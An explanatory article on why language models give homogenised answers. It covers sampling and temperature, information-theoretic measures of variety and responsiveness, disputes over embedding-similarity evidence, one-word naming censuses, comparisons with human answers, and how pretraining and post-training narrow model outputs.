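# Why language models give similar answers to different questions, and whether prompts or context can change this

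## What it means for a model's answers to be too alike

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. People ask them for stories, business plans, medical information and financial advice. Many of the answers resemble one another more than the task or circumstances require, a tendency researchers call homogenisation.

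Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to divide their savings among investments. One is 30, has no debts and will not touch the money for three decades. The other is 70 and will need it within five years. Both describe themselves as "aggressive" investors, meaning they will risk large losses for the chance of large gains. A competent human adviser would give them very different advice.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes, debts, attitudes to risk and other circumstances varied independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. To see which details mattered, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the recommendation from the client's details. With GPT-4o, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting how much money went into shares. The 30-year-old and the 70-year-old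 would therefore probably get similar advice about shares if they stated the same risk tolerance. The newer GPT-5.4 drew on more of the profile, though risk tolerance still carried 55% of the weight.

Ross and Lo argue that people can see the fault without knowing the ideal portfolio, because the right rule, whatever it is, should not depend on just one questionnaire answer. Each recommendation can look sensible by itself, so a client who reads only their own is unlikely to notice the fault. It shows up only when someone compares the advice that many clients received.

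### How a model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a version simplified to four possible next words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

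A chatbot's software combines the user's question with the developer's standing instructions and feeds the text to the model, which returns a probability for each possible next word. The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore differ only because of the random draws, while answers to different prompts can also differ because the probabilities are different.

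Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The model first computes a raw score u for each word, and the software divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(word i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In their chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin calculate this for the same four words. At τ = 1, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. It rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, so nearly every draw gives the same word. At τ = 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even chance among the four. "All" remains the most likely word at every setting, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

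Training determines the scores. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not make it an assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The later stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then makes an answer more likely if people prefer it to an alternative, or if a model standing in for them scores it higher. Developers also commonly reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as math problems.

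All of this training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. A prompt changes only the text that the model works from, and its effect ends when the conversation ends.

The main dispute about homogenisation depends on this difference. If training has pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer whatever the prompt, sampling again will mostly return that answer, and only further training could spread the probability out. But if rewording the prompt or giving the model more facts makes other answers likely, users can get those answers without any retraining. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, concluded that the remedy had to come mainly from training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reporting that prompting alone reliably raises the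 measured diversity of answers.

### Three kinds of sameness

"The answers are all alike" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Within-model repetition means one model gives much the same answer each time someone asks it the same question. For example, a writer might ask for an opening line in each of ten separate conversations and get ten variations on one line.

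Between-model convergence means that different models give much the same answer to the same question. It matters to anyone who consults a second model for a second opinion. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions and reported a good deal of similarity both within and between models. The true amount is uncertain because any two answers to the same question share a subject and so resemble each other somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to this shared subject, although some remains after they allow for it.

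The two investors had a different problem. Their prompts differed in ways that should have affected the answer, but they got nearly the same one. Responsiveness is the degree to which an answer changes when relevant facts in the prompt change. A model's answers can be varied without being responsive, for example if it suggests the same five distinct business strategies to a steelworks and a bakery. They can also be responsive without being varied, if it always gives the steelworks one recommendation and the bakery another.

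### Variety and responsiveness in numbers

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, separates the two exactly. Let X be the situation described in the prompt and Y the answer. The variety of the answers is their entropy, written H(Y) and measured in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is zero when the answer is always the same, and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, as with a fair coin. It then divides into two parts:

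H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

H(Y) is the variety among the answers from all situations pooled together. H(Y|X) is the average variety within a single situation, which comes from the random draws. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the part that corresponds to responsiveness. It measures how much knowing the situation helps an observer predict the answer and, equally, how much knowing the answer helps an observer guess the situation.

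Suppose a model advises two equally common kinds of firm, and must tell each firm either to differentiate (offer something distinctive at a higher price) or to compete on cost. It recommends "differentiate" to 95% of firms of the first kind and 85% of firms of the second. Across all firms, 90% of the answers are "differentiate", which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Within the two kinds, the entropies are 0.29 and 0.61 bits, which average 0.45. The difference of 0.02 bits is the model's responsiveness, so less than a twentieth of the variety in its answers is explained by the kind of firm asking.

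The table sets this model beside some others.

| What the model does | Total variety (bits) | Variety within a situation (bits) | Responsiveness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends "differentiate" 95% of the time in one situation, 85% in the other | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Always recommends "differentiate" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin in both situations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always gives one answer in one situation and the opposite answer in the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
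| Has four strategies, two for each situation, and picks at random within the pair | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-flipper would pass any test that measured only whether answers vary, but its advice would be worthless. The model with four strategies shows that answers can be both varied and responsive.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found the coin-flipper's fault in AI agents, models that carry out a task over several steps. They applied the identity to the reasoning that the agents wrote before each action. In some training runs, the reasoning stayed varied for any one input but stopped depending on which input it was, a failure they call template collapse. In outline, their test checks whether the model's own probabilities can match a piece of reasoning to the prompt it came from. With 64 prompts to choose among, chance would succeed 1.56% of the time, and fully collapsed reasoning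 does no better. Across their experiments, one measure of this link to the input had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance on the task, while the correlation for measures of entropy was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14. These agents were solving puzzles and navigating websites, which is different from giving a person advice, but the results show that a developer who measures only variety can miss the loss of responsiveness.

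The figures depend on the experimenter's choices. Even an excellent adviser will show less responsiveness when the questions are about two similar bakeries than when they are about a bakery and a steelworks. The experimenter also has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy with two options and hard with page-long answers. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) avoids this sorting. It starts from scores for how similar the answers are to one another and how similar the prompts are, then splits total diversity into a part found within prompts and a part due to differences between prompts. The total is the product of the two parts rather than their sum, but the idea is the same.

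Mutual information also does not measure whether a change in the answer was a good one. A model that recommended cost-cutting to exactly the firms that should differentiate, and differentiation to those that should cut costs, would score a full bit. So would a model that always chose the option the user listed first, if the prompts differed in the order of the options. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, found that reversing the order of the options shifted a model's advice. Similarly, a model that stereotypes people by name, recommending different careers to two who are equally qualified, responds to the prompt in a way it should not. Responsiveness is good only when the answer follows facts that bear on the question. The advice to Ross and Lo's investors followed their stated risk tolerance, which is relevant,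 but neglected most of the other facts, so a high score for the profile as a whole could still hide the fault.

### When sameness is right

Some questions, such as what the capital of France is, should get the same answer every time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the word "diversity" means little until the task is specified, and they sort tasks into eight categories according to what should differ between two answers.

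| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer appears |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method, with the answer fixed |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
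| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual angle |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot, setting and tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

In mathematics, two answers should agree on the number but can usefully reach it by different methods. In fiction, different wording is not enough, because a reader who gets the same plot twice has still read the same story. Confusing these kinds of task does harm either way, by making answers too varied or too alike. When Jain and colleagues gave models general instructions to be diverse, the models began giving about two different answers to questions that have only one correct answer.

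They also checked their categories against human judgement. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or meaningfully different using their own judgement, and eleven others did so using the taxonomy's definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Language models given the taxonomy as a guide also came close to the unguided readers, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.94. Embedding similarity, a common automatic score that represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists, had a lower correlation of 0.78, and a simple comparison of vocabulary had one of 0.63. The study is small, with 15 pairs per category and no mathematics problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it suggests that general-purpose similarity scores miss some of what readers care about.

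Answers to a single question can need to agree in some respects and vary in others. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on which doses are dangerous and which drugs interact, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Anyone measuring how similar such answers are has to decide which part to compare.

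The taxonomy covers several answers to one prompt, so it does not settle how much an answer should change from one person to the next. Advice can call for one kind of variation without the other. Someone choosing among gifts may welcome a new suggestion each time. The 70-year-old investor may be best served by the same cautious recommendation each time, as long as the 30-year-old gets a different one.

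### What sameness costs

When a model gives advice without accounting for a person's circumstances, that person is worse off. A lack of variety is harder to notice because each user may be quite happy with their own answer, and the loss appears only across a group whose members have all had much the same idea.

The best summary of the evidence for that collective loss is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 19 studies and compares ideas, designs, writing or art that people produced with generative AI against work produced without it. The work produced with AI was more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the pooled difference at 0.334 standard deviations, based on 61 estimates, which is a small effect. If the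 similarity measurements follow the usual bell curve, one taken at random from the AI users would be higher than one taken at random from the others about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in looser exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity carries over into later work done without AI, and that it appears outside the laboratory when comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Only a few studies address either point, and they treat both as tentative. They also do not conclude that AI makes people less creative, since one person's work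 can improve in quality while becoming more like everyone else's.

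## How alike the answers are, and compared with what

Any two answers to the same question have something in common, so a similarity score means little by itself. To detect homogenisation, a researcher has to compare the score with a baseline, the similarity expected without homogenisation. Much of the disagreement about how far models converge comes from the choice of baseline.

### Turning two texts into one number

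Most studies of longer answers use embedding similarity. The researchers run each answer through an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The program's training gives texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions, so the angle between two arrows indicates how close the texts are. The usual score is the cosine of that angle:

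similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

If each answer is a list of only two numbers, answers at (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5. The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so they score 24/25 = 0.96. An answer at (4, −3) scores 7/25 = 0.28 against the first. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Some researchers instead report the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so similar answers get low numbers. For a whole set of answers, they average over every pair, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 answers.

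Two embedding models can give the same pair of texts different similarity scores, so a 0.8 from one model is not equivalent to a 0.8 from another. The score also rises when two texts share a subject, format or length, even if their ideas differ.

### Fifty answers to each of a hundred questions

*Artificial Hivemind* tests models on requests that people really make. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4 and had GPT-4o pick out those with many acceptable answers. The 26,070 it selected make up a collection called Infinity-Chat. The main tests used 100 of them, including requests for a motto, a description of some phone cases and a metaphor about time. Three people checked each question. For 89 of the 100, at least two of the three agreed that it had several valid answers, and about a third of the individual judgements allowed for more than 20.

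Each model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the software excluding the least likely words at every step. For 79% of the pairs of model and question, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Average similarity was only slightly lower for questions that at least one person thought had over 20 reasonable answers (0.800) than for the rest (0.837).

Some models repeated themselves less than others. With qwen-max, a large model from Alibaba, the answers to 92 of the 100 questions had a similarity score above 0.8, compared with only 20 for Qwen2-0.5B, one of the smallest models in the study. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so this doesn't show that the small model is a better source of ideas.

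Different models also gave similar answers to the same question. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, scored 0.81. Both of those models opened a description of the phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

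Rewording the question made little difference. Jiang and colleagues had a model write four paraphrases of each of 30 questions and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. Answers to the original wording had an average similarity of 0.821 with one another and 0.781 with answers to the paraphrases. Because the paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning, they should produce much the same range of answers. The result suggests that users will not get much variety from chance differences in phrasing. It is less relevant to wordings chosen to get unusual answers.

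### One dominant metaphor

The best-known result in the paper concerns the metaphor about time. Twenty-five models gave 50 answers each, and Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 in two dimensions, with similar answers close together. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to reproduce this with 15 newer models and 12 topics, including love, travel and the Internet. They also obtained the original answers of 43 of the models in the first study. They first objected to the picture, which used principal component analysis to reduce hundreds of dimensions to the two directions in which the points spread out most. In the new data, those two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the spread, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 directions. Even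 in the flat picture, the time metaphors formed about six visible groups.

Next they ran three kinds of clustering algorithm on the full lists of numbers. Every one found more than two clusters for every topic, but the counts ranged from 4 to 52, depending on the algorithm, its settings and the topic. The results are decent evidence that there aren't just two clusters, but they vary too much to be good evidence for any other number.

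A more direct test is to read the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 note what each answer in both sets compared time to, without using embeddings.

| What the answer compared time to | 750 answers from 15 newer models | 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The next most common image | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
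| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. Weaving is not the second most common image in either set. One metaphor dominates, followed by many rarer ones such as fire, a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher.

This correction does not make the models look more varied. Of the 750 newer answers, 132 were menus that offered the user a choice of metaphors, and these produced most of the less common metaphors. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of options, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, was 1.86 for these answers, so they were slightly less diverse than an even split between two metaphors, which would give exactly 2.

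Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they care about the tail because it suggests that a different prompt could bring out more of the rare metaphors. That argument is weaker for a person using one model, because the menus came mostly from five of the 15 models and the researchers did not test whether each model had its own tail.

Time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Of the 12 topics, it had the least variety within each model's answers and the third least when all the models' answers were pooled.

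### How similar should two answers be?

The larger dispute is about the 0.8 threshold. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the calculation and got a median of about 0.11, with only one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. An average of 0.8 looks extreme beside these figures, but they come from comparing unrelated texts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two answers to the same question will be far more alike than that, whoever writes them. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges this, describing the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

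Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. For 15 questions, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in each answer, and pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70. For 50 questions, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. So even answers with different ideas score close to the threshold.

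| Pairs of answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as *Artificial Hivemind* reported them | 81% | 61% |

The test in the last row used a sampling method meant to increase diversity, and ordinary sampling gives figures at least as high. The full set of pairs passes the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared question accounts for only part of the similarity.

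The similarity that remains above the stricter baseline is hard to interpret. The baseline may be too high, because it comes from models' own answers. If all the models write in a similar style, even their different ideas will look alike, and the baseline will hide some of the homogenisation it is supposed to reveal. But some similarity above the baseline is unavoidable, because people answering the same question will sometimes have the same idea, and their answers will then be more alike than answers based on different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Even identical answers are weak evidence of homogenisation by themselves, since most people asked to complete "as busy as a ___" would presumably say "bee".

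Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, and only those could show how much repetition is normal. This matters especially for the river, which people have used as a metaphor for time since the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that repeatedly uses it may have lost the variety in human writing or may be reproducing that writing accurately. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they paid people online to answer three questions. They did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

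They had a similar complaint about another of the original measurements. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The average was about eight, which is closer to the count for distinct styles, but no one knows what 25 independent writers would score.

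The measurement of within-model repetition has held up better. Using 15 newer models and different questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers, close to the original result, so the effect persists in newer models. The meaning of the figure is still unclear, because an average of 0.8 could come from 50 light rewordings of one idea, or from one common idea and a minority of quite different ones.

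### Counting words instead

One way to avoid these problems is to ask for answers that either match or don't. In a small test reported in *Are all LLMs the same?* (2025), Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history and compared the dates. Two lists from ChatGPT had 18 events in common per 100, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini had 14, so switching companies added only a little variety. The lists mentioned the fall of Rome hundreds of times but never the fall of Angkor, the Khmer capital. However, he had no lists by people to compare them with, and the models' lists rarely contained exactly 200 dates.

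In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 short requests to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Nearly all the requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and one asked the model to pick a word. Each request started a new conversation with no other instructions, at a requested temperature of 1. After merging plurals and spelling variants, Parikh had 78,348 usable answers and could count matches without an embedding model or a language model as judge.

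Of all the answers naming a tree, 95% were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools, "rose" 92% of the flowers and "Sahara" 99% of the deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. The median share for a category's most common answer was 58%. A few categories had no clear favourite. For example, "honesty" was the most common virtue, with only 23% of the answers. When a model could pick any word, it chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers (46%). The next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times.

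The 87 models from major American, Chinese and business-focused developers gave slightly more concentrated answers than the full set, so small or unusual models were not the cause. These 87 picked "serendipity" 49% of the time, compared with 28% for the other 18. The one-word format had a limited effect. When Parikh dropped the length instruction and read the first answer that each reply settled on, the models still chose "oak" 95% of the time. Names of people were an exception. Asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly said "Picasso", but in free replies they most often chose Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because his usual name doesn't fit in one word.

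Parikh's results suggest that models don't simply pick the words they have seen most often. Parikh compared their answers with a word list that combines frequencies from many collections of text. The modal answer had the highest word frequency of all the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet only 4 of 828 vegetable answers were "potato", while 92% were "carrot". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that models picked. Drawing from the models' own answers in proportion to word frequency would produce the modal answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

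Frequency still has some influence, since within a category, models tended to give more common words more often. The test also counts every use of a word, not just the times people offer it as an example of a vegetable. It therefore rules out the simplest version of the frequency explanation, but models may still have learned which examples people typically give.

### Scoring a single model

To find out which models conform most, Parikh gave each one a score based on surprisal, a measure of how unlikely an answer is. He compared each of a model's answers, a, with the answers that all the other models gave to the same request:

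s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers, including any that only the scored model gave. Adding 1 to the count keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers. Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models.

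Suppose the other models name a cheese 124 times, answering "cheddar" 111 times, "gouda" 7 times and "brie" 6 times. The scored model answers "cheddar" twice, "gouda" once and "manchego" once. There are four different cheeses, so N + V is 128. "Cheddar" has a surprisal of −log₂(112/128), or 0.19 bits. "Gouda" has −log₂(8/128), or 4 bits, and "manchego", which no other model named, has −log₂(1/128), or 7 bits. The average over the four answers is about 2.8 bits.

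The real scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were unique to it. In a sample of these, most were valid, but some were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese developers 1.59. Models that hobbyists and small firms had adapted, often to play characters, averaged 2.50.

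A model can score high either by having a steady preference that other models lack or by scattering its answers widely. Claude Fable 5 showed a steady preference, naming gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. WizardLM-2, one of the adapted models, scored 3.04 bits mainly by scattering. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category, WizardLM-2 fell to 1.95 bits, while Claude Fable 5 changed little, from 1.76 to 1.81.

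Part of the conformity comes from how companies run their models. Twenty-five of the models can either write out reasoning before they answer or reply directly. When asked to name a cheese, these models averaged 1.54 bits on their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off, so reasoning made their answers more conventional, at least on this task.

### Models compared with people

Parikh also compared the census with human answers. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list as many members of various categories as they could, and had recorded what each student wrote first. In 18 of 20 categories that both studies covered, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers. On average across the 20, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. "Oak" was the first tree for 95% of the models and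 31% of the students.

The exceptions were occupations, where the two groups' answers were almost equally alike, and countries. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. People who share a circumstance can give very similar answers to questions related to it.

These shares pool eight answers from each model, so they reflect both how often each model repeats itself and how often different models agree. Parikh separated the two in 14 categories by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The most common answer then took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. A second model will usually give the same answer as the first to such a question,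 and models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative.

The models gave 92% of their votes to answers that at least one student had also given, but they rarely gave the less common ones. For example, 14% of the students named "orange" as their first fruit, but it came up only 3 times in 828 model answers.

This is not a matched experiment, because the students wrote lists while the models gave one word. The 20 categories also over-represent those with an obvious favourite answer. For six categories, the students had seen a differently worded question, so Parikh gave their exact wording to a smaller group of 44 models. The students were a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap with the models.

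Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models the same three creativity tests. In the alternative uses test, participants think of unusual uses for a common object. For example, a book could be a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling (Duke University, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*). In the other two tests, participants write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before, and list ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. The study tested 102 people recruited online and 22 models. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer.

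Judged one at a time, the models did about as well as the people. They were slightly more original on the first and third tests and slightly less original on the second. The main difference appeared when the researchers compared participants' answers with one another by embedding distance, where a low figure means the answers are alike.

| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
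|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

These gaps are large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. An answer can look original even when everybody else gives it too. For example, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) found in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in over 90% of its lists on the test of unrelated words.

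In Wenger and Kenett's first version of the alternative uses test, models wrote longer answers than people, which can raise embedding similarity by itself, so the researchers reworded the test until the lengths were close. They also repeated the comparison using only the one-word answers, and found a distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. The gap had shrunk from 0.28 to 0.14, so the form of the answers may account for up to half of the original gap, but models' answers were still more alike than people's.

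They also had to consider that participants might secretly use a chatbot, which spoiled the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues. They removed 12 of the original 114 participants as suspected bots and compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests before chatbots were common. The earlier group's answers were somewhat more varied on the alternative uses test and somewhat less varied on the other two, so cheating seems unlikely to have distorted the human baseline much.

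Telling the models to be creative narrowed the gap but did not close it. The strongest instruction, which asked for bold and novel answers and promised $200 for the top score, raised the distance on the alternative uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, well below the 0.738 between people. Even an instruction to be bland and unoriginal raised it, to 0.492. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reached the same overall conclusion. According to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, the journal version's tests also showed that raising the temperature made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

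Together, the two comparisons with people make a better case for homogenisation than *Artificial Hivemind* did. Parikh's human data are old and come from a slightly different task, but exact matching avoids the problems with embeddings. Wenger and Kenett did use embeddings, though their human participants and models did the same tasks. Both comparisons found that models' answers were much more alike than people's. The evidence comes only from naming tasks and creativity tests, which are far from most of what people ask chatbots to do. The size of the effect is still unknown for everyday requests like those in Infinity-Chat. Schaeffer and colleagues say the most valuable next experiment would be to collect a matched set of human answers.

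### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different companies within each group. On the alternative uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 Infinity-Chat questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers drew one model per company and period at random 1,000 times and found a decline every time.

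The size of the decline is less certain. Patel and colleagues did not control for answer length. In Wenger and Kenett's study, the wording that produced longer answers also produced a lower distance between models (0.427 compared with 0.459). If newer models write longer lists of uses, the extra length could explain some of the decline on that test.

Parikh's one-word answers don't have this problem, and the results are more mixed. Across six major families of models, later releases were slightly more conformist on average, but the trend weakened enough that chance could explain it when he compared large models only with large ones and small with small. The families also moved in different directions. Google's Gemini became more conformist, falling from 2.11 bits for version 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, as did OpenAI's models, from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Claude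 models became steadily more conformist until the Opus 4 series, but several later ones became less so, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Others from the same generation, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed close to the consensus.

Both results can be right. Patel and colleagues compared models with others released at about the same time, while Parikh compared each model with the whole field, old and new. Models' answers could become more like those of their contemporaries without becoming more like the most common answers across the whole field.

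The largest change in the census was between two DeepSeek models. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories. Its successor, V3.2, scored 3.23 bits, the third highest of all 105 models, and did so in only 7 categories. Both were built on the same pretrained model, so the difference came from later training.

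## How training narrows the answers

When asked to name a tree, language models nearly always answer "oak", but most of the American students named another tree first. This gap is surprising because the models learned to predict human writing. Most explanations attribute it to post-training. Researchers disagree about which part of post-training removes the variety, and about whether post-training creates the bias toward certain answers or strengthens one the model already had.

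### What pretraining contributes

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Its predictions are most accurate when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so if a third of writers finish a sentence with the same word, the ideal probability for that word is one third. In principle, pretraining therefore reproduces both the variety in human writing and its most common choices.

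A base model's answers depend heavily on the words just before them. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave two base models 15 tasks, such as picking a random digit or rolling a die. They started each reply with one of 100 openings, from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers after each opening. A base model favoured the digit 7 after one opening and 1 after another. The openings carry no information about the digit, but they belong to different kinds of writing, which a base model continues differently.

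Starting the text with a typical chatbot phrase can make a model's answers much narrower. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Meta's Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The model could therefore give this narrow set of answers before it was trained as an assistant. Their source is less clear, since web text now contains a lot of chatbot output. Qwen3, from Alibaba, needed less prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may have included more text in the style of instructions and answers.

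Shared web text can explain part of the agreement between companies' models. Parikh took about six of the most popular answers in each of his 96 categories and checked the probabilities that several base models gave them. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. So models from different developers start with many of the same preferences.

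Pretraining cannot explain all of this convergence. Base models sometimes have different favourites. With the chatbot opening, Llama 3.1 mostly compared time to a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly chose a thief, though all three most often compared doubt to a shadow. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues also found that the frequency of phrases in the pretraining text could not by itself predict where models would converge, which agrees with Parikh's result for single words. A shared ranking also doesn't explain the size of the favourite's lead. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the overall favourite ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised its average share of the candidates' probability from 44% to 58%.

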